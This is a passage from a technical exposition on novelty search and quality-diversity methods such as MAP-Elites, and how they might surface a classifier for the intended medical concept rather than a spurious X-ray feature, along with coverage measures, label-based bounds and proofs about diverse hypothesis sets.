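Versions differ mainly in how they fill the archive. Some add the most novel candidates and others add random ones, according to *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020). The basic loop is still in use. *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026) uses the same score and an archive threshold, but its candidates are artificial landscapes for testing optimization algorithms.

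The search can't directly target an empty region of behavior space, because nobody knows in advance which genomes lead there. It can only mutate candidates and measure their behavior. Lehman and Stanley argue that this is still much more efficient than trying every genome, because many genomes produce the same behavior and the environment limits which behaviors are possible. For example, a maze robot can only stop somewhere inside the walls.

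### Minimal criteria

Nothing restricts the patterns of answers a classifier can give, so a network with random weights can answer very unusually on new X-rays. Novelty search would reward it for that even if it got half of the training labels wrong. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) makes the general point that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains.

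Minimal-criterion novelty search adds a minimum standard, set by the designers, that candidates must meet to reproduce. Among those that meet it, the search rewards novelty alone. *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* bases this method on an analogy with nature, where every successful organism has to survive and reproduce but can do so in many different ways. For X-rays, the standard could be 99% accuracy on the labeled images, which both the lung rule and the drain rule would meet.

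A high standard creates a problem at the start, when no random network meets it. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes a progressive version in which the standard starts at the lowest possible fitness and rises with the population. In generation $g$, candidate $i$ scores

$$\text{score}(i) = \begin{cases} \text{novelty}(i) & \text{if } \text{fitness}(i) \geq m_g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

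The criterion $m_g$ moves gradually toward a chosen percentile of the current population's fitness and never falls. If designers choose the 50th percentile and the median accuracy is 70%, the criterion moves toward 70%.

This could work against the intended concept when that concept is harder to learn. If drain rules reach 95% accuracy while the first lung rules are still at 80%, the rising criterion may eliminate the lung rules before they have time to improve. A fixed criterion avoids this, but the search must then start from networks that already fit the labels, and ordinary training tends to produce drain rules.

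### The MAP-Elites loop

A minimal criterion treats all candidates that meet it as equally good. Quality-diversity methods also try to improve each kind of candidate. *Quality Diversity* (2016) defines their task as dividing the behavior space into niches and finding the best possible candidate in each.

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced the best-known method, MAP-Elites. A designer looking for fast robots might choose height and weight as the descriptor and divide each into ranges, which gives a grid of cells. The search then tries to find the fastest robot in every cell:

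1. Generate some random candidates, measure the quality and descriptor of each, and put each in the cell for its descriptor. If several land in the same cell, keep only the best.
2. Pick a stored candidate at random, copy it and mutate the copy.
3. Measure the copy's quality and descriptor.
4. Store the copy if its cell is empty or if it is better than the candidate already there, which it then replaces. Otherwise discard it.
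5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

*Quality and Diversity Optimization* (2017) describes repeating this loop several million times. The result is typically a few thousand good solutions, according to *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, an overview from the French laboratory LORIA. The overview lists recent uses of MAP-Elites, including Google's AlphaEvolve, which searches for new mathematical results, and Meta's search for adversarial prompts for Llama 3.

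Searching all the cells at once can work better than searching each one separately. A mutated copy of a tall robot might be the best short robot so far, even though no series of improvements to short robots would have led to it. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than separate searches did.

They also point out that some cells may stay empty, either because no possible candidate belongs there or because the search failed to find one. An empty cell looks the same in both cases. Researchers usually report archive coverage and the QD-score, which is the summed quality of all stored candidates.

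### What the quality score and the descriptor each do

Each candidate has a quality score, which measures how good it is, and a descriptor, which specifies what kind of candidate it is. MAP-Elites uses the descriptor to assign each candidate to a cell and compares quality only between candidates in the same cell. A slow robot therefore keeps its place if every other robot of that height and weight is slower.

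*DEI* (2026), for example, uses computer programs that fight one another in a shared memory. One part of the descriptor is the program's length multiplied by its average lifespan in battle, and the other is the share of the memory it touches. A separate fitness score decides which program keeps a cell.

For X-ray classifiers, the natural quality score is accuracy on the labeled images, and the drain rule and the lung rule both score perfectly. If the descriptor puts both rules in the same cell, MAP-Elites keeps whichever it finds first, usually the simpler one, because a new candidate has to score strictly higher to replace the old one. It could therefore find the intended concept and discard it. Novelty search has a similar weakness, since a lung rule with the same descriptor as an archived drain rule is no more novel than another copy of the drain rule.

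*Quality Diversity* calls a descriptor aligned with quality if searching for new behavior tends to produce better candidates. A maze robot's final position is highly aligned, because a search that keeps finding new positions eventually reaches the exit. The number of legs on a walking robot is not highly aligned. For classifiers, designers want a descriptor aligned with accuracy on the target data, but they can't measure that alignment without the target labels.

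### Where descriptors come from

Designers usually choose the descriptor by hand. Lehman and Stanley recommend fitting it to the problem, and *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) still says that expert users set the axes of the MAP-Elites grid. In *Agent Spaces*, Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021) object that the results then depend on what the designers believe about the problem. This objection is serious for the hospital, because designers can build a descriptor that detects reliance on drains if they know that drains are the spurious feature, but otherwise they may leave drains out.

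Another approach is to learn the descriptor from the candidates' behavior. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (Paolo, Coninx and colleagues, 2021) describes several methods that use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress a long record into a few numbers and reconstruct the record from them. In AURORA, which Cully introduced in 2019, the compressed numbers serve as the descriptor and determine the candidate's cell. A successor called TAXONS also favors candidates whose records the autoencoder reconstructs badly, since a bad reconstruction suggests that similar behavior was rare in its training data. The paper's own method, STAX, uses both signals and adds local searches that improve any candidate that earns a reward. In the paper's three test environments, STAX performed about as well as existing methods while needing less prior information.

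Learned descriptors reduce the need for expert knowledge, but they can miss kinds of behavior that the search hasn't found, because the autoencoder learns from the candidates found so far. If all of those candidates rely on drains, their answers may differ mostly because some candidates are more sensitive to faint drains than others, and the compressed numbers may describe little else. Retraining the autoencoder during the search helps only after the search finds a candidate with a different kind of behavior.

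In *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search*, Meyerson, Lehman and Miikkulainen instead learn the descriptor from tasks the search has already solved. They start with a generic descriptor that records how often a robot takes each action in each sensory state, then give more weight to the features that differ most between successful robots and the initial population, or that vary most among successful robots. In new mazes, the learned descriptors outperformed both hand-designed and generic ones. A hospital could do something similar if it had other diagnostic problems whose right answers it knew, but this would help only if those problems resembled the new one.

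Human judgments can also supply a descriptor. For example, a radiologist could look at heat maps of the image regions that three classifiers rely on and say which two are most alike. A model trained on many such comparisons could place similar classifiers close together, and the search could use these positions as the descriptor. A language model could also make the comparisons, or it could sort candidates into named categories, which MAP-Elites can handle as easily as numbers. *DéjàQ* (2026), which evolves training questions for a language model, uses only categories in its descriptor. Such judgments could separate drain detectors from lung detectors without target labels, but only if the judge distinguishes between them.

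### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Several recent changes concern the grid. Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Dominated Novelty Search*, point out that designers have to set its boundaries in advance, that many cells may be impossible to reach, and that the number of cells grows exponentially with the length of the descriptor. Their method has no cells. It scores each candidate by its mean distance to the $k$ nearest candidates of higher quality:

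$$\tilde f_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in K_i} \lVert b_i - b_j \rVert,$$

where $K_i$ is the set of those $k$ candidates, and $b_i$ and $b_j$ are descriptors. The search removes the candidates with the lowest scores. A mediocre candidate survives if it behaves very differently from all the better ones, but not if a better one does much the same thing. This method beat MAP-Elites on two of three simulated robot tasks, matched it on the third, and also did better in mazes where the descriptor listed many positions along the robot's route.

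A candidate gets an infinite score if no other candidate has higher quality. If quality is accuracy on the labeled X-rays, every rule that fits them perfectly gets an infinite score, so the method can't rank a lung rule above another copy of the drain rule. Using the training loss as the quality score would break most of these ties. A drain rule with a slightly higher loss than another drain rule would then score close to zero and be discarded, while a lung rule would be far from both and be kept.

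*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) uses an archive with a limited number of cells whose positions change during the search. Once the archive is full, the method finds the two cells whose centers are closest together. If a new candidate is farther from every center than those two are from each other, the method replaces one of the two cells with a new cell around the candidate. The cells therefore spread out over the behaviors that the search can reach.

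Other work changes how the search produces new candidates. *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* reports that a new crossover step speeds up the search. According to *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026), most variants keep the basic MAP-Elites loop and differ only in how they produce candidates. Such changes can help a search reach more cells, but they can't separate two concepts that the descriptor puts in the same cell.

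### From robots to classifiers

To apply these methods to classifiers, designers need a descriptor of what a classifier does. The most direct choice is its list of predictions on a fixed set of unlabeled inputs. Raisbeck and colleagues call the equivalent for agents "primitive behavior." It consists of the actions an agent takes in a chosen set of states, and the distance between two agents is a weighted sum of the differences between their actions. When every input has equal weight, the distance between two binary classifiers is the number of inputs on which they disagree.

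The descriptor should be based on unlabeled inputs from the target distribution. *Evolving Genetic Programming Classifiers with Novelty Search* finds that novelty search with a domain-specific descriptor is a realistic alternative for ordinary supervised classification. But a descriptor based on labeled images can't distinguish between rules that all fit the labels.

Suppose a hospital picks ten unlabeled X-rays in the same proportions as the earlier example: three with a collapsed lung and no drain, one with a drain and a healthy lung, three with both a collapsed lung and a drain, and three with neither. The table shows the predictions of the four rules from that example and of a fifth rule, which reverses the drain rule's answers on images with a scanner mark. All target images have this mark.

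| Rule | Lung only (3 images) | Drain only (1) | Both (3) | Neither (3) | Disagreements with the drain rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung (intended) | 111 | 0 | 111 | 000 | 4 |
| Drain | 000 | 1 | 111 | 000 | 0 |
| Both | 000 | 0 | 111 | 000 | 1 |
| Either | 111 | 1 | 111 | 000 | 3 |
| Drain, swapped if marked | 111 | 0 | 000 | 111 | 10 |

MAP-Elites can use each of the 1,024 possible patterns of ten predictions as a cell. Each of the five rules in the table falls in a different cell. More images can separate more rules, but the number of cells soon becomes unmanageable. Thirty images give $2^{30}$ cells, or over a billion, and a search that tried ten million classifiers would fill less than 1% of them.

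Novelty search can use long descriptors without a grid, but it doesn't favor the intended concept. Suppose the archive contains only the drain rule and $k = 1$. The swapped rule is then the most novel in the table, with a score of 10, and the lung rule scores 4. Once the swapped rule is in the archive too, the lung rule still scores 4, more than "either" (3) or "both" (1). But 252 of the 1,024 patterns score 5, because they differ from each archived rule on exactly five images. Most of these patterns don't correspond to any sensible rule about lungs and drains. How many of them the search finds depends on how easily mutations can produce them without worsening the fit to the labels.

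Even a classifier in the right cell may not follow the intended concept. It only has to give the right answers on the ten images, and a network can do that by relying on quirks of those images. A real lung rule that later lands in the same cell replaces that classifier only if its source accuracy is higher.

### Compared with disagreement training

Minimal-criterion novelty search with this descriptor has much the same aim as disagreement training, which is to find hypotheses that fit the source labels and differ on target inputs. The methods differ mainly in that disagreement training uses a gradient, which indicates how to change every weight in a network to increase disagreement while keeping the fit. Novelty search uses random mutations, so it may have to test many candidates before finding an improvement.

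This means evolutionary search takes a lot of compute for large networks. Checking a million classifiers on all 112,120 images in CXR14 would take about 112 billion predictions. Designers could reduce the compute by evolving only the last layer on top of fixed features, but this limits the candidates to those features. However, evolutionary search can use descriptors that have no gradient, such as a radiologist's judgment.

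The methods also compare hypotheses differently. D-BAT averages a new network's penalty over all the earlier networks, whereas novelty search uses only the distances to the nearest neighbors. If two earlier hypotheses give opposite answers on every image, any third hypothesis disagrees with them on an average of 50% of the images, so average disagreement can't guide the search. Novelty search with $k = 1$ still favors a hypothesis halfway between the two over a near-copy of either.

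Disagreement training usually keeps a handful of hypotheses, and versions based on input gradients keep a few dozen at most, while MAP-Elites can keep thousands. A larger set has more chances to include the intended concept, but choosing from it can take more labels. With two possible answers per image, each label can at best halve the number of remaining patterns of answers, so choosing among 1,024 patterns takes at least ten labels. When the descriptor consists of predictions on ten images, labeling those ten images is enough to identify the right cell, though that cell may be empty.

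## How coverage is measured and how gaps can be detected

A search can return thousands of candidates without including the intended concept, so designers need a way to measure the quality of a candidate set. Best-of-K accuracy and accuracy after matching compare the candidates with the intended concept, which requires its true labels on target data. Disagreement rate, archive coverage, QD-score and uniformity don't require those labels, but they don't measure whether the set contains the intended concept.

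### Measures that use the true labels

Best-of-K accuracy is one minus the smallest target error of any hypothesis in the set. Benoit and colleagues compute it by assuming an oracle that always picks the best hypothesis. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) also pick the best network this way, but separately for each test set. A different network may be best on each one, so high scores on two test sets don't show that any single network does well on both.

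Like other averages, best-of-K accuracy can also hide errors on small groups. In the hospital example, the "either" rule gives the set {drain, either} a score of 90% but is wrong about every healthy patient with a drain. Benoit and colleagues therefore report worst-group accuracy for a data set of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, meaning the lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird type and background. The set {drain, either} scores 0% by this measure.

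Small labeled samples also inflate the score. If 20 hypotheses all guess at random on 100 labeled images, the highest-scoring one will get about 59 right on average.

Accuracy after matching measures whether the set recovers a whole list of known concepts. Nothing in the training determines which head learns which concept, so Daniels and colleagues use the true test labels to assign heads to concepts before scoring them. With $F$ heads and $F$ concepts, the score is

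$$\max_{\pi} \; \frac{1}{F} \sum_{i=1}^{F} \Pr_{x \sim p_T}\big[h_i(x) = C_{\pi(i)}(x)\big],$$

where $\pi$ assigns each head $h_i$ a different concept $C_{\pi(i)}$. Ten heads allow more than 3.6 million assignments. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) avoids trying them all by using the Hungarian algorithm, which efficiently finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation between learned and true concepts. In their test on the four-picture collages, Lee and colleagues instead take the best head for each concept separately, which allows one head to count for several concepts.

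The next table shows these measures for four pairs of rules from the hospital example. The last column uses the grid from the previous section, in which each cell is one possible pattern of predictions on ten X-rays.

| Candidate set | Best-of-K accuracy | Accuracy after matching to lung and drain | Disagreement rate | Cells filled (of 1,024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung, drain | 100% | 100% | 40% | 2 |
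| Lung, second copy of lung | 100% | 80% | 0% | 1 |
| Either, both | 90% | 90% | 40% | 2 |
| Drain, drain swapped if marked | 60% | 70% | 100% | 2 |

After matching, the pair {either, both} scores higher than two copies of the lung rule, even though it contains neither concept exactly. Best-of-K accuracy is therefore a better measure for a designer who only wants the lung rule. The pair that disagrees most has the lowest best-of-K accuracy.

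### What disagreement leaves out

The disagreement rate is the share of target images on which two hypotheses give different answers, averaged over all pairs if there are more than two. When there are only two possible answers, exactly one hypothesis is wrong on each disputed image. The errors of the pair therefore add up to

$$\epsilon_T(h_1) + \epsilon_T(h_2) = d + 2w,$$

where $d$ is the disagreement rate and $w$ is the share of images on which both are wrong. For the set {drain, both}, the errors are 40% and 30%, $d$ is 10%, and $w$ is 30%, because both rules miss every untreated patient.

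Designers can measure $d$ without labels, but they need labels to measure $w$, and neither hypothesis can have an error below $w$. A disagreement rate of 40% proves that at least one hypothesis has an error of 20% or more, but no disagreement rate can prove that either is good.

Rubinstein and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and counted how many different answers each ensemble gave per image. On slightly corrupted photographs, an ordinary ensemble gave 1.09 answers on average, while their diversified one gave 5.00, the maximum. But the best network's accuracy rose only from 75.7% to 77.2%, and an ensemble that varied only the training settings reached 77.4% with 1.11 answers per image. The comparison is imperfect because they took the diversity figures from the ensembles that were best at detecting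 unfamiliar images and may have tuned the ensembles differently for the accuracy test.

### When disagreement does track error

In one setting, disagreement between networks can indicate how often they are wrong. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks in the ordinary way on the same images, changing only the random seed. The two networks disagreed on new, unlabeled images at a rate close to their error rate. For example, networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of test images when only their starting weights differed.

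Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble is calibrated. Calibration here means that if 80% of the networks give a certain answer on a group of images, that answer is correct for 80% of the group. Suppose that a share $q$ of networks answer "collapsed lung" on some group of X-rays, and that a share $q$ of those patients really have one. Then:

- Two randomly chosen networks disagree with probability $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$, since either one can be the one that answers "collapsed lung".
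- A randomly chosen network misses a collapsed lung with probability $q(1-q)$ and raises a false alarm with probability $(1-q)q$, so its error is also $2q(1-q)$.

At $q = 0.8$, both are 32%. The networks disagree with each other exactly as often as they disagree with the truth.

Complete spurious correlations break this link. If every seed produces the drain rule, the networks never disagree, but their error in the hospital example is 40%. They all clear every patient without a drain, but half of those patients have a collapsed lung, so the ensemble is badly calibrated on the target data. In the earlier equation, $d$ is zero and all of the error is in $w$.

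The link between disagreement and error holds under some shifts. Jiang and colleagues also tested networks on PACS, which contains photos, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. With pretrained networks, disagreement approximately matched error for most pairs of training and test styles, but not from photos to cartoons, from photos to sketches or from sketches to photos. Their theorem covers any test distribution on which the ensemble is calibrated, but they acknowledge that checking calibration takes labeled test data, which defeats the purpose of using unlabeled data.

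The theorem is also about the average error of ordinarily trained networks, while containment depends on the best member of a set. If designers train the networks to disagree, the disagreement rate mostly reflects how strongly the loss favored disagreement.

Training classifiers to disagree can still help detect that a problem exists. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) take a classifier already in use and train others to match it on its training data but contradict it on a small batch of new, unlabeled inputs. They weight the disagreements so that contradicting the original on the entire batch counts for less than getting one more training example right. They then repeat this with a batch of unseen inputs from the training distribution. If disagreement is easier to achieve on the new inputs than on those from the training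 distribution, the test indicates a potentially harmful shift, sometimes from as few as ten inputs.

For the hospital, a positive result would suggest that the training labels don't determine the answers for the new ward's X-rays. That would be a reason to generate alternatives to the current classifier, but not evidence that any of them tracks collapsed lungs.

### Measures of an archive

Archive coverage is the share of cells that are filled, regardless of how good the candidates in them are, while the QD-score adds up those candidates' quality. In the small maze experiment from *Quality Diversity*, the archive had 1,024 cells and a robot that reached the exit scored 1,000, so a perfect archive would have had a QD-score of 1,024,000. Three MAP-Elites runs reached 100% coverage but had QD-scores of only about 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, because many of their robots never left a dead end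 near the start.

Very different archives can also have the same total score. A score of 500,000 could come from 500 perfect robots and 524 empty cells, or from 1,000 robots that are each half as good.

The maze experiment computed quality from the shortest drivable route to the exit, which was not available to the search. The equivalent for X-rays would be accuracy on the target data, which requires the true labels. If quality is instead measured as accuracy on the source data, all rules that fit the training labels score equally, so the QD-score of an archive of such rules depends only on the number of filled cells.

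Uniformity measures how evenly the candidates are spread over the behavior space. One simple version is

$$U = -\frac{1}{\ln t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} s_i \ln s_i,$$

where $t$ is the number of cells and $s_i$ is the share of candidates in cell $i$. It is 1 if every cell has the same share and 0 if all the candidates are in one cell. But an even spread gives the lung rule no special treatment. If 100 candidates occupy 100 randomly chosen cells out of 1,024, the chance that they include the lung rule's cell is about 10%. Even a full archive may lack the concept, since a cell can hold many different rules.

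Researchers can, however, detect one kind of gap without labels. If a novelty search's archive is too small, the search can cycle, returning to behaviors whose records it has discarded. To check for this, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021), in *BR-NS*, take the population from an early generation, recompute its novelty at later generations, and divide by its original novelty. The average ratio should be below 1, because behaviors already visited should no longer look new. A ratio above 1 suggests that the search may be cycling. Even if the ratio is below 1, the search may still have missed the intended concept.

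### Planting a known concept

Designers can't compute best-of-K accuracy for a problem whose answers they don't know, but they can test the same search on problems whose answers they do know. A planted-concept test works as follows:

1. Choose a concept with reliable labels, such as an enlarged heart.
2. Build a training set in which it always occurs together with some other feature, and a target set in which the two come apart.
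3. Run the search without giving it the target labels.
4. Use the hidden labels to check whether any hypothesis has a target error within the tolerance.
5. Repeat with other concepts and count how often the search succeeds.

Data sets with many annotations make such tests easy to construct. Lee and colleagues used CelebA, which has over 200,000 celebrity photographs, each labeled for 40 attributes. They picked two attributes, such as a slightly open mouth and lipstick, and made them perfectly correlated by removing every training image in which only one was present. Forty attributes form 780 pairs, although tests on pairs that share photographs and attributes are not fully independent. Daniels and colleagues also varied the mix rate of their target data from 10% to 100% to see where each method starts to fail.

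The earlier limit of almost 14% for twenty successes in twenty runs comes from a short calculation. If the search misses the planted concept with probability $p$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with such a record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. For 40 trials, this gives

$$(1-p)^{40} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 7.2\%.$$

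A search that recovers the concept in 40 out of 40 trials could still miss it about once in 14 attempts. One miss in the 40 trials would raise the upper limit on the miss rate to about 11.3%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 trials without a miss.

These figures apply only to problems drawn in the same way as the planted ones, and running one problem with forty random seeds still tests only one problem. Designers also have to fix the search settings and the tolerance in advance, because tuning them until the planted concepts appear would inflate the success rate.

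The hardest part of testing with planted concepts is choosing ones that resemble the real problem. People have already named and labeled the planted concepts, which may be easier to learn than a subtle sign of disease. The number of competing concepts also matters. In Lee and colleagues' collage test, two heads were too few to recover four concepts well. If a hospital tests two heads on planted pairs, they could do very well and then fail on X-rays where drains, scanner marks and the patient's position all predict the label.

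### Estimating what further runs would find

Designers can also ask how likely another run is to produce something new. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, answers this by counting the types that have appeared exactly once. If $N_1$ types appear once in $n$ independent draws, the estimated probability that the next draw is of an unseen type is

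$$\hat{M} = \frac{N_1}{n}.$$

Suppose a hospital runs a search 50 times from different seeds, keeps one hypothesis per run, and groups the hypotheses by their predictions on ten unlabeled X-rays. It gets the drain rule 31 times, the "both" rule 12 times, the "either" rule 4 times, and three other patterns once each. The three patterns seen only once give an estimated chance of $3/50 = 6\%$ that the next run will produce a new pattern.

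This works because a hypothesis is new relative to the other 49 only if its pattern appears once among the 50, as three did here. The runs are independent and interchangeable, so the last run is as likely as any other to produce such a hypothesis. The expected share of the 50 hypotheses whose pattern appears only once therefore equals the probability that the 50th run finds a pattern the first 49 did not. For a large number of runs, this is nearly the same as the probability that the next run finds a new pattern.

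The estimate requires independent draws from a fixed procedure. Candidates within one novelty search aren't independent, because each new one depends on the archive, and neither are the heads of an ensemble trained to disagree. Designers would have to treat each complete run as a single draw. The estimate also depends on how they group the hypotheses. If they grouped networks by their predictions on 10,000 images instead of ten, nearly every network would have its own pattern and the estimate would be close to 100%.

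A more serious limitation is that the estimate covers only what the search can produce. If the procedure has zero probability of returning the lung rule, that rule adds nothing to the unseen probability, however important it is to the hospital. For example, all 160 networks in the collage experiment by Teney and colleagues relied on the handwritten digit. If we group the networks by the picture they use, we get a single type that appears 160 times, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero even though three of the four concepts are missing.

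A low estimate is therefore a reason to stop repeating the same search, but not a reason to believe that the set is complete. The search can also easily miss a rule that it rarely produces. If each run has a 1% chance of returning the lung rule, there is about a 60% chance that 50 runs will all miss it.

### Checking the chosen hypothesis with labels

Labeled target examples provide much stronger evidence. Suppose a search returns $K = 20$ hypotheses, and a radiologist then labels 100 randomly chosen X-rays from the ward. One hypothesis labels all 100 correctly, so the hospital selects it. How large could its target error still be?

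Take a single hypothesis with a target error above $\epsilon$. It gets each random image right with probability less than $1 - \epsilon$, so the chance that it gets all $n$ right is less than

$$(1-\epsilon)^n \leq e^{-\epsilon n}.$$

The hospital had 20 hypotheses to choose from, and any bad one among them could have been lucky. The chance that at least one bad hypothesis gets a perfect score is at most the sum of their individual chances, which is no more than $K e^{-\epsilon n}$. Setting this equal to the accepted risk $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives

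$$\epsilon = \frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{n} = \frac{\ln(20/0.05)}{100} \approx 6.0\%.$$

With 95% confidence, the selected hypothesis has a target error of at most about 6%, so the set contains the intended concept to within that tolerance. The calculation doesn't depend on how the search works, what the spurious concept is, or how often the concepts disagree.

Enlarging the set raises the limit only a little. An archive of 5,000 candidates would raise it to 11.5%, and labeling 200 images instead of 100 would then lower it to below 6%. If the hospital had committed to one hypothesis before seeing any labels, $K$ would be 1 and the limit would be 3%.

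The result holds under three conditions:

- The set is fixed before anyone looks at the labels. If the hospital retrains its networks after a poor result and tests them on the same 100 images, the calculation no longer applies. The search also mustn't have used those images as unlabeled data, since a network can learn to give particular answers on them.
- The labels are correct. If the radiologist also mistakes drains for collapsed lungs, the drain rule can pass.
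- The images are a random sample from the target distribution. Images from another hospital don't qualify, and neither do the ones on which the hypotheses disagree most.

The last condition rules out using the labels from the disagreement ranking as a certificate. In the earlier example, the "both" rule got a perfect score on such images. Lee and colleagues prove a separate bound for random labels, but it covers the number needed to identify the best head. For the set {drain, both}, that number is about 880 for 95% confidence, and the best head in the set is still the "both" rule.

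The same 100 labels can also reveal a gap. A hypothesis with a target error of 5% or less would make ten or more mistakes on them less than 3% of the time. So if every candidate makes at least ten mistakes, the hospital can conclude with more than 95% confidence that the set doesn't contain the intended concept at a 5% tolerance. The hospital doesn't need to correct for the number of candidates, because if the set did contain a hypothesis within that tolerance, the conclusion would be wrong only if that particular hypothesis made ten or more mistakes.

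A random test sample can still miss failures on rare cases. If untreated patients make up 1% of the ward, a hypothesis that gets all of them wrong has a 37% chance of getting 100 random images right. To certify performance on those patients, the hospital would have to label a random sample drawn only from their X-rays, and finding 100 such patients could mean examining about 10,000.

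## Proofs that diverse hypotheses can all miss the intended concept

Labels can show that a finished candidate set is good enough, but designers would like to know in advance that a diverse search will include the intended concept. Pagliardini and colleagues motivate D-BAT with a picture in which four hypotheses fit the training data and are spread as far apart as possible. They thus "cover the entire space of possible solutions", so the unknown best rule is close to one of them. Without further assumptions, even four million hypotheses can't cover that space.

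### Counting the possible labelings

Suppose a hospital has $n$ unlabeled target X-rays, which can be labeled in $2^n$ ways. Benoit and colleagues point out that a sufficiently flexible network can fit the training labels and still produce any of these labelings, because the training labels constrain only the training images. If we know nothing else about the intended concept, it could correspond to any of the $2^n$ labelings.

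Allowing some errors reduces the number of hypotheses needed. With ten images and one error allowed, a hypothesis is close enough to its own labeling and to the ten labelings that differ from it on one image. That makes 11 of the 1,024 labelings, so being near all of them takes at least $1{,}024/11$, or 94, hypotheses. The same argument for $n$ images and $t$ errors gives the sphere-covering bound from coding theory:

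$$K \geq \frac{2^n}{\sum_{i=0}^{t} \binom{n}{i}}.$$

The sum counts the labelings within $t$ errors of a single hypothesis. For 100 images and 10 errors it is about $1.94 \times 10^{13}$, while $2^{100}$ is about $1.27 \times 10^{30}$. A set that is near every possible concept therefore needs at least $6.5 \times 10^{16}$ different labelings. The minimum falls quickly as the tolerance grows, but it becomes practical only when the tolerance is nearly useless:

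| Errors allowed on 100 images | Minimum number of hypotheses |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ |
| 10 | $6.5 \times 10^{16}$ |
| 20 | $1.8 \times 10^{9}$ |
| 30 | about 25,000 |
| 40 | 36 |
| 50 | 2 |

Two hypotheses are enough in the last row because, for any rule and its exact reverse, one of the two gets at least half of the intended labels right, whatever those labels are. This pair has the highest possible disagreement rate, but it guarantees only chance accuracy.

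The bound concerns the worst case, but a typical labeling is no easier to reach. Fewer than one in ten trillion of the possible labelings lie within ten errors of any hypothesis in an archive of 5,000. Collecting more unlabeled images makes the problem harder, because at a fixed 10% tolerance, every ten extra images multiply the minimum archive size by roughly 40.

### Many hypotheses, none better than guessing

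No realistic set of hypotheses can be near every concept, and even a diverse set can contain nothing better than guessing. Benoit and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2 that for $n$ target inputs, there is a set of $2n - 1$ hypotheses in which every pair disagrees on at least half of the inputs and no hypothesis has an accuracy above 50%.

Four X-rays are enough to see why. Suppose all four show a collapsed lung, so the intended labels are 1111, and the search returns seven hypotheses that fit the training data and label these images as follows:

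1010, 1100, 1001, 0000, 0101, 0011, 0110.

Six of them get two images right and 0000 gets none right, so the best accuracy is 50%. Every pair disagrees on at least half of the four images, because each labeling contains an even number of 1s and changing a single answer would make that number odd.

This set does very well by the measures that the training methods use. The labelings 1010 and 0101 disagree on every image, which is D-BAT's ideal. Any two of the labelings 1010, 1100 and 1001 are statistically independent, so three DivDis heads that produced them would have zero mutual information between each pair. On each image, three of the seven hypotheses output 1 and four output 0. This is the most even split possible, so no other seven hypotheses could have a higher average disagreement rate.

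For larger $n$, the proof uses a Hadamard matrix, a square table of $+1$s and $-1$s in which any two rows match in exactly half of the columns. One way to build such tables is to start with a single $+1$ and double the size repeatedly:

$$H_{2m} = \begin{pmatrix} H_m & H_m \\ H_m & -H_m \end{pmatrix}.$$

The bad set then takes five steps.

1. Take a Hadamard matrix with $n$ rows and add the negative of each row, which makes $2n$ rows. A row differs from its own negative everywhere and from every other row in half of the columns.
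2. Replace each $-1$ with 0, so that every row is a possible labeling of the $n$ inputs.
3. Pick any row and compare it with the intended labels. In each column where they differ, flip the entries of all $2n$ rows.
4. The chosen row now equals the intended labels. The number of places where any two rows differ hasn't changed, because flipping a whole column preserves every match and mismatch in it.
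5. Remove the chosen row. The remaining $2n - 1$ rows all disagree with one another, and with the intended labels, on at least half of the inputs.

For $n = 4$, doubling gives the rows 1111, 1010, 1100 and 1001, and their negatives are the other four labelings in the example. The flipping step works for any target labels, so a bad set of this kind exists for any intended concept.

Benoit and colleagues state the result for target sets of any size, but their construction needs a Hadamard matrix with $n$ rows. Beyond sizes 1 and 2, such a matrix can exist only if $n$ is a multiple of 4. The statement is false for three images. It would require five hypotheses that differ from one another and from the intended labels on at least two images, but at most four labelings of three images can all differ from one another by that much. Cook (2026), in *Constructing Hadamard matrices*, notes that the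 construction works for every power of 2, and that as of August 2026 nobody had proved it possible for every multiple of 4. Explicit matrices are known for all multiples of 4 below 2,000, so the gap has little practical importance. A hospital could set aside up to three images to reach a multiple of 4.

Benoit and colleagues also extend the result to problems with a prime number $q$ of classes and $n = q^m$ target inputs. For these problems, there are $qn - 1$ hypotheses such that any two agree on at most $1/q$ of the inputs and none has an accuracy above $1/q$. With three classes and 81 images, there are 242 such hypotheses, each right on at most 27 images.

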